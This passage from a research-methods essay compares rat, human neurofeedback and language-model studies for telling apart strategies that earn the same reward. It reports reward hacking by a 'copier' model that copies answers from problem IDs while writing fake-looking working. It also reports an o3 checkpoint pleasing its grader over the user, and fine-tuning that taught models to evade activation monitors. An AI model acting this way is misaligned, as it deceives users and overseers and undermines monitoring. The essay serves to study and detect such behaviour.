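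Stable latents can still differ for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as the layout of an answer. Comparing runs with the same known strategy would show which differences arise without a change in strategy. A crosscoder with partly frozen decoders would show how many differences the method can produce without freely learning its directions. A latent about the ID is worth testing by intervention if it appears in the comparison between a solver and a copier but in neither control.

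The intervention matters most when the dictionaries show no difference. The solver and the copier may both have a stable latent for the number in the ID, with decoder vectors of equal length. Changing that latent's value in each run could still change the copier's answer but not the solver's. If a strategy is defined as what a model relies on, the two runs would then have different strategies even though they share every latent.

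## Use the designs of human and animal learning studies

Psychologists had to tell apart strategies that earn the same score long before language models existed. A rat that always finds the food in a maze may have learned where the food is, or it may have learned to turn left. Its success rate is the same either way, so researchers designed experiments that separate the two. Some of these designs work even better for models than for rats, because a model with frozen weights can take the same test thousands of times without learning from it.

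### The same food from the other side

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, trained rats in a plus-shaped maze where they always started in one arm and found food in another. Suppose the start is in the south and the food is in the west. A rat can learn to head for the west side of the room, guided by what it sees around the maze (place learning), or to turn left at the junction (response learning). Both rules lead to the food on every trial.

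The rats trained for seven days before the first test, according to *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, an encyclopedia article. In the test, called a probe trial, the rat starts from the opposite arm, in the north. A place learner still goes west, which now takes a right turn, while a response learner still turns left and ends up in the east arm. Like a wrong problem ID for the maths models, the new starting point makes two rules that always agreed in training lead to different choices.

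Most untreated rats went to the familiar place in the probe on day 8, but repeated the familiar turn in a second probe on day 16. They had changed strategy with practice while still finding the food. Before each probe, Packard and McGaugh injected some rats with lidocaine, an anaesthetic, to briefly silence either the hippocampus, which is important for remembering places, or the caudate nucleus, which is important for habits.

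| Region silenced | Probe on day 8 | Probe on day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Place | Turn |
| Hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
| Caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

Silencing the hippocampus with lidocaine removed only place learning, and silencing the caudate nucleus removed only the turn. If lidocaine had merely confused the rats, it should have disrupted both strategies. The rats with a silenced caudate nucleus on day 16 went back to the place, so they had kept their knowledge of where the food was after they stopped using it. A maths model that has switched to copying might likewise keep the ability to solve problems, so finding that ability in its activations would not show that it is solving them.

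### How much one probe can tell

The change from place to turn does not always happen. *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum* (2018) describes 12 rats in a T-shaped maze. The time they took to reach the reward levelled off at about four seconds by day 5. It did not differ detectably between the rats that later chose the place and those that chose the turn. The two strategies were equally common on both day 8 and day 16.

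Yet eight of the 12 rats switched between the two probes. Since the totals stayed the same, four must have switched in each direction, so a count of strategies across the group would have missed all eight switches. These rats may not have changed strategy, though, because each had to enter one arm or the other, and even a rat choosing at random received a label. Two random choices differ half the time, so if all 12 rats had chosen at random, six would appear to switch on average, and eight or more would appear to switch about 19% of the time.

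More probes would help, but a rat learns something from each one, unlike a model with frozen weights. The model can also give an answer that neither strategy predicts, whereas the rats had only two arms to choose from.

An older design tests whether an animal relies on one specific cue. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a 2021 review, describes a maze that Hugh Blodgett designed, in which rats started in the north and found food in the west. The room looked the same on all sides except for a reflective disc, ten inches across, just outside the maze. For the probe, the experimenters moved the disc to the other side of the room. A rat that used the disc should then go east, while a rat that had learned a turn should still go west. In Packard and McGaugh's maze, by contrast, a place learner could have used anything visible in the room.

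For a copying model, the equivalent of moving the disc is moving the problem ID to another line. This tests how the model finds the ID, whereas substituting a wrong ID tests only whether the model uses it. One copying model may look for the words "problem ID" while another uses whatever number is on the second line, and both would earn the same reward until the ID was moved.

A probe also makes the situation unfamiliar, which could itself change behaviour. To check for this, researchers can add a change that looks just as odd but for which the rival strategies produce the same answer, such as an ID in a new format that still contains the correct answer. If the solver and the copier both start failing on this control, the failures on the wrong ID are harder to interpret.

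### What people say they did

Unlike rats, people can describe their strategies, and neurofeedback studies show how useful those descriptions are. Participants see a measure of their own brain activity and usually get no instructions on how to change it.

In *Learning to modulate one's own brain activity*, Kober, Witte and colleagues (2013) gave 20 people ten training sessions each. Half tried to strengthen their sensorimotor rhythm, electrical activity at 12 to 15 cycles per second that usually appears when a person is still but attentive. The others tried to strengthen faster gamma activity. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the signal, a bar on the screen showed its strength, and participants earned points while the bar was above a threshold.

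Blinking and tensing muscles can also raise the recorded signal, which would be a human form of reward hacking. To prevent this, the researchers monitored the frequencies that blinks and muscle activity affect, and withheld points whenever the signal at those frequencies became too strong.

The points are a poor measure of learning, however, because the threshold was reset after each run to the person's average in that run. Someone with a steadily strong rhythm would therefore earn points at about the same rate as someone with a steadily weak one. Kober and colleagues judged success by the strength of the rhythm itself.

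In a neurofeedback study by Kober and colleagues, every participant named a strategy after the first session, such as imagining colours, relaxing or cheering on the feedback bar. After the tenth session, four of the ten people training their sensorimotor rhythm named none. All four had improved over the sessions, while the other six had barely changed on average. The researchers suggest that control had become automatic for the four, and recommend telling participants not to try too hard.

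This evidence comes from only four people. Their improvement between the first and last sessions was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and they had started about one standard deviation ahead of the others. In the gamma group, the only person who named no strategy got worse. The reports also came after the training, so success may explain what people reported, since those who saw the bar rising may have stopped trying new ideas.

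Participants also reported "no specific strategy" in *Ability to Gain Control Over One's Own Brain Activity* (Kober, Witte and colleagues, 2017), which compared 20 people who prayed or meditated at least a few times a month with 20 who did so rarely or never. After one session, the first group reported having no specific strategy more often than the second. Fourteen people in the first group had improved, compared with ten in the second.

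Neither difference is convincing. The researchers compared 13 categories of strategy and found a significant difference in only this one. If the groups did not differ at all and the categories were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%.

The difference in improvement between the groups is significant only with a one-sided test. Improvement meant a rise in the ratio of the sensorimotor rhythm to the slower theta rhythm. One person could raise this ratio by strengthening the sensorimotor rhythm and another by weakening theta, so the same improvement could reflect different changes in the brain.

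### How well the reports predict success

Researchers who sort the strategy reports themselves may see what they expect to see. In *How Much Do Strategy Reports Tell About the Outcomes of Neurofeedback Training* (Autenrieth, Kober and colleagues, 2020), two people sorted the reports independently, without knowing the research question or how well any participant had done. The reports came from 62 people who had each trained their sensorimotor rhythm for one session. Agreement between the two raters, corrected for chance, was between 0.88 and 1 for every category.

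The reports nevertheless did little to distinguish the people who improved from those who didn't. Of the 13 people who mentioned breathing, 62% had improved, compared with 50% of all participants. At that 50% rate, eight or more of 13 people would improve by chance more than a quarter of the time. Autenrieth and colleagues found no evidence that any one strategy worked better than another. The only person who reported no strategy failed to improve, which contradicts the earlier pattern, but one person is too few to support a conclusion.

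Part of the difficulty is that people reported 2.7 strategies on average, and only 7% reported just one, so a single report at the end doesn't show which strategy the person was using when the rhythm became stronger. The measure of success may also be unreliable. It counted anyone whose rhythm strengthened at all over the session, and 31 of the 62 people met it, the number expected from random drift. Autenrieth and colleagues reply that few people were close to zero change. That is some evidence of two real groups, but they judged it from a histogram.

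Longer training doesn't make the reports much more useful. In *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy based Neurofeedback of Prefrontal Cortex Activity* (2016), Barth, Strehl and colleagues trained 13 people for eight sessions to increase the supply of oxygenated blood to the front of the brain. Twelve succeeded, but the reported strategy seemed to make a difference in only five people. For one of the others, calculating, finding words and reciting the alphabet all gave about the same signal.

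Overall, these reports predict success weakly and inconsistently. People may still describe their thoughts accurately, since they can have a thought that isn't what moves the bar. Agreement between raters shows only that they understand a report in the same way. Assigning strategies at random would better test whether they work. Autenrieth and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of this kind, on a different brain signal, in which people told to use emotional imagery did worse than people given only vague instructions. Cui and colleagues did something similar by prompting language models for one strategy at a time.

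Researchers should also distrust a model's account of its own method. The copying model that Wang and colleagues trained wrote out working that looked like a solution. Training can also shape a model's working more directly than it shapes a person's report, because the working is part of the output that earns the reward, whereas nobody paid the participants for what they wrote afterwards. But researchers can cut or edit a model's working and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a report written after the session.

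### Many patterns behind one signal

Brain-computer interfaces show why a score can leave so much open. Such a device converts the activity of many neurons into a few numbers, for instance the horizontal and vertical speed of a cursor. In the simplest case, a table of weights M turns a list of firing rates n into a velocity v:

v = M·n.

Any change d in the firing rates for which M·d = 0 leaves the cursor's movement unchanged. For example, if the speed is one neuron's firing rate minus another's, rates of 5 and 3 give a speed of 2, and so do rates of 8 and 6. With 100 neurons and two speeds, the activity can vary in at least 98 independent directions without affecting the cursor.

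A learner will not use all of these possibilities. *Successful single-session neural self-regulation through neurofeedback varies between features* (Syrjänen, Silva and Astrand, 2026) cites experiments on macaques by Sadtler and colleagues (2014) as evidence that some patterns of brain activity are easier to change than others. So the equation shows how many patterns would earn the score, much as the near-optimal set does for policies, and the learner's existing habits limit which of them it uses.

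In human neurofeedback, different patterns of brain activity can also earn the same score if the score averages over places or times. Barth and colleagues found that five people could activate the front of the brain throughout training. Two others could do so only in the second half of each attempt, two only in a small area at a time, and three only irregularly. An average over the whole region and the whole attempt would hide most of these differences.

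Syrjänen and colleagues looked for such differences over time by having 20 people train four rhythms, one per session. They counted someone as a learner if the signal was on the right side of the threshold for more than half of the session after an initial baseline.

| Rhythm | Goal | Learners out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal theta | Strengthen | 0 |
| Occipital alpha | Strengthen | 12 |
| Sensorimotor | Weaken | 19 |
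| Central beta | Weaken | 18 |

Everyone controlled at least two rhythms by this standard, and Syrjänen and colleagues conclude that failing at neurofeedback is not a fixed personal trait. But nearly all the successes in the last two sessions could reflect a general decline across frequencies. When people weakened the sensorimotor or beta rhythm, the other frequencies weakened too, and theta weakened even when people were trying to strengthen it. A gradual decline from something else, such as fatigue, would count as success in two sessions and failure in another. All 20 people received real feedback, so there was no comparison group to show how large the decline would have been without it.

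The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's signal and clustered the curves. They describe two kinds of learner, those who change steadily and those who level off. However, they fixed the number of groups at two after looking at the curves, so all 1,000 repeats of the clustering had to return two. The same method divided the theta curves into groups of three and 17, although nobody had learned to strengthen theta. Syrjänen and colleagues present the theta groups as differences among people who failed, which may be right.

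The strategy reports only weakly support the groups. For alpha, one group mostly described visualising things or doing mental tasks, and the other described physical activities such as cycling. For the sensorimotor and beta rhythms, no theme matched the groups. A language model was given the group labels and used to search for these themes, and a human then checked the results. The model could therefore look for a theme to fit each group, which Autenrieth and colleagues' raters could not do.

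### Matched feedback

Learners who receive different feedback may differ in brain activity just because they saw different things. For example, a bar that keeps rising on the display is encouraging whether or not the learner's own brain activity moved it. To rule out this explanation, researchers can show two people the same display and let only one of them control it.

*Matched neurofeedback during fMRI differentially activates reward-related circuits* (Guler, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) did this with 12 people in pairs matched by age and sex. Everyone tapped their fingers in a brain scanner while watching feedback on how strongly motor cortex activity favoured one side. Both members of a pair saw feedback from one member's brain, so it was real for that person and a sham for the other.

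The two groups saw identical displays, so the displays can't explain why their brain activity differed. People with real feedback had more activity in areas including the visual cortex, while those with sham feedback had more in areas including the anterior cingulate cortex. This might be because only real feedback responded to people's efforts, or because of which six people were in each group. The difference in activity isn't a sign of successful learning, because neither group improved significantly.

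For fine-tuning, the equivalent is a second run that receives the first run's rewards. Both runs get the same prompts in the same order, and each answer from run B receives whatever reward run A earned at that point. B's reward r then doesn't depend on what B wrote. For a prompt x and an answer y that B samples, the average push on its weights is

E[ r · ∇ log p(y | x) ] = E[ r ] · E[ ∇ log p(y | x) ] = 0,

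because the second factor is always zero. B still changes through random fluctuations and any biases in the training algorithm. If a crosscoder or a clustering method finds the same change in both runs, that change can't be evidence of a strategy for earning reward. Neurofeedback in language models allows a similar control, in which a second model sees scores from the first model's activations.

This control equalises the rewards A and B receive during training, but not their skill. B will usually do worse than A on new problems, so the control can't replace a comparison between two runs that both learned the task. It shows how much of a difference from the starting model would arise without learning to earn reward.

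### Two groups of learners, or one range

In *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding*, Szlak, Aberg and Paz (2021) report two groups among people who learned from reward. In each of nine conditions, participants chose between two shapes 50 times. One shape had the better outcome with probability P and the other with probability 1 − P. The best strategy, called maximising, is always to choose the shape more likely to have the better outcome. Many people instead use probability matching, choosing each shape about as often as it has the better outcome.

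These strategies don't earn the same reward. If P is 0.75, maximising wins 75% of the time, and matching wins

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%.

Szlak and colleagues connect the two strategies with one number, λ, which sets how much a person ignores losses. Let c be the probability of choosing the better shape and α the learning rate. After a win with that shape, c rises by α·(1 − c). After a loss, it falls by (1 − λ)·α·c. Starting from c = 0.6 with α = 0.1, a win raises c to 0.64. A loss lowers it to 0.54 if λ is 0 and to 0.57 if λ is 0.5, and leaves it at 0.6 if λ is 1.

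The long-run behaviour follows from the average change per trial. With λ = 0, the average change is

α(P − c),

so c settles at P, which is probability matching. With λ = 1, losses have no effect, and the average change is

α · c(1 − c)(2P − 1).

This is positive whenever P is above one half and c is between 0 and 1, so c rises towards 1 and the person eventually maximises. Intermediate values of λ allow every mixture of the two, which gives no particular reason to expect two separate types of people.

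The researchers estimated λ for 71 people in all nine conditions and applied k-means. To choose the number of groups, they compared the average silhouette value for two to 20 groups. A person's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to others in the same group and b the average distance to members of the nearest other group. Two groups had the highest value.

The analysis could not have chosen one group, because calculating a silhouette requires a second group for comparison. The average silhouette can also be highest for two groups when there are no distinct groups. If people were spread evenly along a line, dividing them into two equal parts would give an average of about 0.63, compared with 0.59 for three and lower values for more than three.

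Other results also fit a continuous range. Szlak and colleagues replaced the groups with each person's position along the main direction of variation in λ and described the brain results as largely identical, though the test of whether strategy affects the brain's response to disappointing outcomes more than to pleasant ones went from p = 0.020 to p = 0.054. The groups also differed in how often they chose the better shape and how fast they learned. Clustering people by their scores instead of λ produced two groups with the same kinds of differences, so "better and worse learners" would describe them about as well as "maximisers and matchers".

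The evidence for stable individual differences is stronger. People with a high λ in one condition tended to have a high λ in the others, with a consistency score of 0.80, which researchers usually consider acceptable or good. People also tended more towards matching when P was only 0.65 and the better shape was hard to identify. So an individual can have a lasting tendency and still behave differently on harder tasks. A model might do the same if it mainly copies the answers it can't work out.

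The brain findings are difficult to interpret. Szlak and colleagues define a high λ as maximising, but later describe people with a high λ as more inclined to match. In the group comparison, matchers had the stronger response to disappointing outcomes in a midbrain region, but the printed correlations with λ imply the opposite. Someone comparing training runs can avoid some of this confusion by plotting every run on the underlying measure, with its direction marked, before naming any groups.

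### What changes when the learner is a model

The findings about people and animals don't carry over to models as directly as the study designs do. With practice, rats switched from going to a particular place to making a particular turn, but that is no reason to expect a maths model to switch from solving to copying. The hippocampus also has no obvious counterpart in a transformer.

The small samples in these studies are partly due to practical limits that don't apply to models. It is easy to test a model on 10,000 problems and measure precisely how often it follows a wrong ID. But when estimating how often training produces copiers, each training run counts as one subject, like one rat, no matter how many problems the model is tested on. A team with four runs therefore has the same difficulty as Kober and colleagues, who had four participants.

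Comparisons between individuals are easier to control in models than in people. Guler and colleagues had to compare people who differ in many ways besides the feedback they receive. Two fine-tunes can start from identical weights, and researchers can test exact copies of a trained model with and without a change to its activations. Those copies differ only in that change, so the result doesn't depend on whether two groups happened to be alike.

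Brain recordings and model activations differ even more. Scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons, mixed with signals from blinks and muscle tension, so they can easily miss a real difference between two people. A model's activations can all be recorded almost without noise, and any two runs will differ in many of them. With enough inputs, even a trivial difference between two runs becomes statistically significant, so its size and its effect on the answers matter much more than its p-value.

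## Separate rival explanations in language-model neurofeedback

A rising score can be hard to explain even when researchers can record everything inside the learner. In neurofeedback experiments on language models, researchers give a model a score based on its own activations, and the model has to change that score, much as people do with a score based on their brain activity. Some models can do this, but the score doesn't show whether they did it by writing different text, with or without using information about their own activations, or by processing the same text differently.

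Three studies have gradually separated these explanations. The models in them learn only from earlier sentences and scores in the same conversation, and their weights never change. The results are therefore little evidence of what fine-tuning does to a model, but the experimental designs are useful for studying fine-tuning, where different strategies can also earn the same reward.

### Labels from the model's own activations

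Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 example sentences, each with a label of 0 or 1. The sentences described moral or immoral behaviour in the first person, but the labels came from the model's own activations. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens to get a list h, and measured how far h extended in a chosen direction w:

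a = w·h.

The label was 1 if a was above the median and 0 if it was below. One direction was the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are ranked by how much of the variation in the activations they account for. Most of these have no obvious meaning.

After the examples, the model had to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit control task, it wrote a new sentence. In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied a random sentence from the dataset, so the model had to shift its activations without choosing any words. They measured success with Cohen's d,

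d = (average a when imitating 1 − average a when imitating 0) / standard deviation.

If the two averages are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 2, d is 1.

A model might also react to the digit 1 itself, regardless of the examples. To cancel any such reaction, Li and colleagues swapped the two labels in half of the conversations, so the same group of sentences was labeled 1 in one version and 0 in the other.

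In explicit control, models could move their activations in the requested direction. The effect grew with the number of examples and was largest for the direction related to morality. Principal components that accounted for more variation were easier to control. The largest Llama model could push its activations along the morality direction beyond the values the sentences normally produced. Implicit control showed a similar pattern, but the effects were much smaller. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small subset of their activations.

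The control was also imprecise, because examples labelled along one direction moved the activations along others too. For the components with the most variation, examples labelled along a different direction usually controlled them better than examples labelled along the component itself. This would make sense if the examples mainly lead the model to write a different kind of sentence, since that changes the activations along many directions.

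### Text of the right kind

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model can succeed at explicit control just by continuing a pattern in the text. If most sentences with the label 1 describe kindness, the model can write another kind sentence, which will produce the right activations without the model doing anything else. Anyone who read the conversation could write such a sentence, so success doesn't require privileged access, meaning information about the model's internal state that an observer can't get from the text.

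They cite an earlier case in which a language model seemed able to detect its own sampling temperature, the setting that determines how random its word choices are. Its reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting, and a different model estimated the temperature just as well from the same text.

Aoki and colleagues extend the objection to implicit control. The model might plan a kind sentence before the researchers insert theirs, and its activations during the inserted sentence could still reflect that plan. They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, the request did change how the model processed identical text, but the model could have worked out what to change from the examples alone. A model might be able to shift its activations without being able to find the target.

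### One sentence for fifty turns

To remove the clues in the text, Aoki and colleagues told the model to repeat one sentence in every reply and maximise a score, without explaining what the score measured. After each reply, a probe read the activations and gave the probability p that the sentence had a certain property, such as positive sentiment. The model then received one of three scores:

- The rewarding score was 100p, rounded down to a whole number.
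- The opposite score was 100 minus the rewarding score.
- The random score was any whole number from 0 to 100.

For example, if p was 0.62, the rewarding score was 62 and the opposite score was 38. A model that could control its activations should raise p under the rewarding score and lower it under the opposite one. The random score provides a baseline in which the feedback contains no information about the activations.

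Each conversation lasted 50 turns. The researchers tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on sentences from three datasets about sentiment, morality and truth. They used about 250 sentences per dataset and probes at five layers. They also asked the model separately after each turn whether the sentence was, for instance, positive or negative.

On the sentiment data, the middle-layer probe's output rose under all three scores. Simply comparing the first and last turns would therefore have made the models appear to control their activations, even when the scores were random.

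The main tests compared the rewarding and opposite scores at the last turn. After correction for multiple testing, 45 of 120 tests showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Half the tests were on the models' answers about the sentence and half were on activations, where only 24 of 60 were significant. The smaller Qwen model had significant results in 19 of 30 tests, but the larger one had them in only six of 30. Every effect was below half a standard deviation.

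The published p-values show that many effects went the wrong way. The tests were one-sided, so a p-value near 1 means the activations clearly moved against the instruction. At least 11 of the 60 activation tests had a p-value above 0.99, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. So the feedback often affected the activations, but not reliably in the direction that would have raised the score.

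Some of the positive results may not reflect control either, because the rewarding and opposite scores give the model different numbers. Once the probe leans towards positive sentiment, the rewarding score is high and the opposite score is low. A conversation full of high scores might make the activations look more positive simply because high scores are good news. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45 significant results, which fits this explanation, though Aoki and colleagues didn't test it.

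They checked whether the models failed because the models didn't know what the score measured. They repeated the experiment after telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations, but not which property the probe measured. This time 38 of the 120 tests were significant, so the extra information didn't help.

### Let another model write

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, separate three hypotheses about why a score moves in the requested direction:

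- Visible feedback: the model learns from the conversation which sentences score well and writes more like them.
- Own activations: the model uses access to its activations to choose its sentences.
- Processing: the model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

Only the last two would count as a model controlling its own activations. In their first experiment, the researchers tested the own-activations hypothesis by letting another model write the sentences. The subject is the model whose activations determine the score, and the writer is the model that writes the sentences and sees the scores. An outside writer can learn from the same conversation as the subject but has no access to the subject's activations. If the subject does better with its own sentences than an equally skilled outside writer does, the subject's access to its own activations could explain the advantage.

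Five models, each with 20 to 32 billion weights, wrote sentences for themselves and for the other four, making 25 pairs. In each 20-turn conversation, the writing model had to either raise or lower a score. The researchers used 42 scores and designed most of them to have no obvious connection with the text. They scaled the scores so that a typical sentence scored 50 and nearly all ordinary sentences fell within a range of 100 points. One score measured how sharply the activations changed direction from one token to the next. In one conversation, a sentence about an ancient library scored 78, while a similar one about a mysterious artefact scored 21.

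For every conversation with real scores, they ran another with random ones. The control effect is

control effect = score with real feedback − score with random feedback,

with the sign reversed when the instruction was to lower the score. This removes changes that occur just because the conversation gets longer.

The writers differed greatly in skill, so a good writer's effect on itself can't be compared directly with the average outsider's. Baldelli and colleagues therefore modelled the effect of writer W on subject S as

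effect ≈ m + a(W) + b(S),

where m is the average over all pairs with an outside writer, a(W) is how much better or worse than average the writer is, and b(S) is how easily the subject's scores move, whoever writes. They fitted these numbers to the 20 pairs with an outside writer, then predicted how much each model would move its own scores. Suppose m is 6, and one model has an a of 10 and a b of 1. The prediction is 17, so if the model moves its own scores by 20, it has an unexplained advantage of 3.

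By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. Both moved other models' scores about as much. The fit predicted how much each moved its own scores, and none of the five models had a significant advantage with its own activations. Without tests in which one model wrote to move another's scores, Gemma's 24-point change would have looked like strong evidence of self-control.

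In the same experiment, sentences written by two of the other models, from the Mistral and OLMo families, failed to move any subject's scores, including Gemma's and Qwen's. Gemma and Qwen still had the instruction and the scores in their context while reading these sentences. If they had achieved their large effects by processing sentences differently, their scores should have moved here too. At least part of their success therefore came from learning which sentences scored well.

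### Compare raising with lowering

The second experiment used a fixed sentence, as Aoki and colleagues had done, but inserted it into every reply instead of asking the model to repeat it. Aoki and colleagues' models had written something else in about 6% of replies. Inserting the sentence leaves the model no choice of text, so only processing can explain a change in the requested direction.

Baldelli and colleagues ran 30 turns with each of 40 sentences on ten models. They measured control by the difference between the two instructions. Let R be the change under the instruction to raise the score, and L the change under the instruction to lower it, each relative to random feedback. The measure is

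D = R − L.

If the score rises by 1 point under the first instruction and falls by 0.8 under the second, D is 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8. If it rises by 3 points under both, D is 0. Subtracting matters because real feedback can move a score regardless of the instruction. For two of the models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it moved the scores in the same direction under both instructions.

Three of the ten models showed a small effect in the requested direction. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest D at the last turn, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B came next with 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B had 0.4, while the other seven models were all within 0.2 points of zero. In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within the first few turns and persisted. It was almost entirely in the later of the two layers that most of the scores used. In Gemma, the effect appeared only near the end, and at the last turn it was visible only when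 the instructions explained what the score measured.

D combines the effects of two instructions, so it must be halved to compare it with the first experiment, where the models could write freely. The average effect per instruction is then 0.9 points for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 11 in the first experiment, and 0.2 points for Gemma, compared with 24. Fixing the sentence therefore removed more than nine-tenths of the effect in both models.

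The remaining effect is probably real for the Qwen models, since it lasted through most of the conversation and appeared across many sentences. The reported uncertainty accounts for the choice of sentences but not the choice of scores, so a different set of 42 scores might give a somewhat different average. The two Qwen models are also closely related, so their results are not fully independent confirmations.

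We don't yet know how the feedback produced the effect. A score of 70 means success under one instruction and failure under the other, so part of D could come from a reaction to success or failure rather than a search for better activations. That reaction would have to push many unrelated scores in the right direction on average, which seems unlikely but possible. Baldelli and colleagues suggest intervening inside the model to trace how the scores in the text influence its activations.

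Random feedback is also an imperfect control because it lacks the similarity between consecutive turns found in real scores. Human studies often solve this by replaying another participant's feedback. Replaying a model's own scores for the same sentence would just reproduce the original conversation. Baldelli and colleagues considered replaying scores from a different sentence, but the choice of sentence would have been arbitrary.

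### What each design can rule out

A positive result means something different in each design. The table shows which hypotheses could still explain it.

| Positive result | Visible feedback | Own activations | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model moves its score by writing freely, as in Li and colleagues | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| A model shifts its activations on a supplied sentence after labelled examples, as in Li and colleagues | Only through a planned sentence | Only through a planned sentence | Possible |
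| An outside writer moves the subject's score, as in Baldelli and colleagues | Possible | Excluded | Possible |
| A subject beats an equally skilled outside writer, as in Baldelli and colleagues | Excluded | Possible | Excluded |
| A model moves its score with one fixed sentence, as in Aoki and colleagues and Baldelli and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded | Possible |

The fourth row depends on the assumption that the effects of writing skill and the subject's responsiveness are additive. A model could beat the prediction without using access to its own activations if its sentences suited those activations for another reason, such as a shared vocabulary.

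Researchers can use the outside-writer design on two fine-tuned runs by having each run read the other's answers. Suppose a probe for copying gives these average scores:

| | Run A reads | Run B reads |
|---|---|---|
| Run A's answers | 80 | 76 |
| Run B's answers | 44 | 40 |

The probe is mostly responding to what the runs wrote, rather than to an internal difference between them. The runs score 80 and 40 when each reads its own answers, but switching to the other run's answers changes the score by 36 points, while switching which run reads them changes it by only 4. The runs also don't score higher overall on their own answers, since the average is 60 for both own and swapped answers. Run A may still be the one that copies, but this probe has added little to what someone could learn by reading the answers.

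Comparing opposite instructions also helps when a team trains a model on a score from its activations. The team could reward one run for raising the score and another for lowering it, with the same prompts and starting weights. Changes that appear in both runs, such as shorter answers, probably come from the training itself. The team would still need to apply the fixed-text test to any difference between the runs, because either model could have learned to change its score by writing differently.

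### When the score doesn't move

A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Aoki and colleagues designed their task so that success would show privileged access, but they note that failure doesn't show its absence. A model might be able to shift its activations but fail to find the right direction from 50 scores. It might control some property the researchers didn't measure. An average over 42 scores can also be close to zero even if the model controls one or two of them.

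The null result with outside writers shows that the models didn't need access to their activations to move their scores, but not that they lack it. A model that can find good sentences from the visible scores may gain nothing from using its activations, even if it has access to them. With only five models, the experiment could also have missed a small advantage.

Still, a precise null result limits how large an effect could be. For seven models, the average difference between raising and lowering was at most 0.2 points on a scale where ordinary sentences span about 100. One of them, Qwen3-32B, also had the fewest significant results in Aoki and colleagues' experiment. Any general control Qwen3-32B has under these conditions must be weak. Both teams caution that more capable models might do better.

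A null result also applies only to the kind of learning the experiment allowed. Baldelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning taught models to evade activation monitors. If a model fails to shift a probe's readings within a conversation, a team therefore can't assume that the probe will remain safe from manipulation when the model is trained on reward. These designs also don't test whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader, because that test requires changing those beliefs.

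## Confirm by intervention which strategy a model uses

Clusters and probes can show that runs differ internally. To find out whether the models' answers depend on that difference, researchers have to intervene on what the strategy supposedly relies on.

A clear separation between activations is a poor guide to what a model uses. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured the distance between activations for positive and negative examples of 50 behaviours, then used the difference between them to steer a model towards each behaviour. The distance explained 0.2% of the variation in how strongly the behaviour appeared. Steering can fail for other reasons, such as the wrong strength, but a wide separation is not enough to show that the model uses the difference.

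A team has to predict the result before intervening, because almost any change to a network alters its output, and it is easy to mistake that for confirmation afterwards. For the maths models, a team might predict that a copier will give the number belonging to a wrong ID on at least 80% of problems, and a solver on at most 5%.

Researchers can alter the input, the model's beliefs or its activations. Altering the input doesn't change the network, so this test usually takes the least effort and has the fewest confounds.

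### Change the input

Swapping the hint works because a copier relies on something in the prompt. A similar test can reveal a model that follows its grader instead of its user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use a test in which the user asks for an odd number while a block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. In a transcript they picked as an illustration, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model satisfied the grader instead of the user.

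One measure of reward-seeking is how far a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The simplest way to change those beliefs is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this with coding tasks on which the grader preferred one style and another party preferred the opposite. When they instructed a model to please one party above all, the test reliably identified that party, with differences mostly around 90 percentage points. Without such an instruction, the o3 checkpoints favoured the grader's style, but the late checkpoint did so no more than the early one, and often less.

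The researchers had expected more reward-seeking late in training, and they think the prompt revealed that the model was being tested. A capable model can recognise a stated conflict as a test and choose what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that, so a reward-seeker looked loyal to its users. The late checkpoint was also worse at following prompt instructions in general, which would weaken its response to any stated preference. However, the case against the prompt version isn't independent support for the fine-tuning method described next, because it relies partly on the two methods disagreeing.

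### Teach two copies opposite beliefs

Contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning changes the belief without mentioning it in the prompt. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and textbook chapters, set in an invented world where some claim is true. Researchers then train the model under test on these documents, which tends to make it treat the claim as fact. The documents describe what the grader and others prefer but never how AI models respond, because the model could imitate a response described there.

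Teaching a model a single belief gives an ambiguous result. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts to use them. It may be doing so to get the reward, or because it inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional European Union law favored comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and used comprehensions.

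They therefore give the grader and another party opposite preferences, and teach a second copy of the model the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

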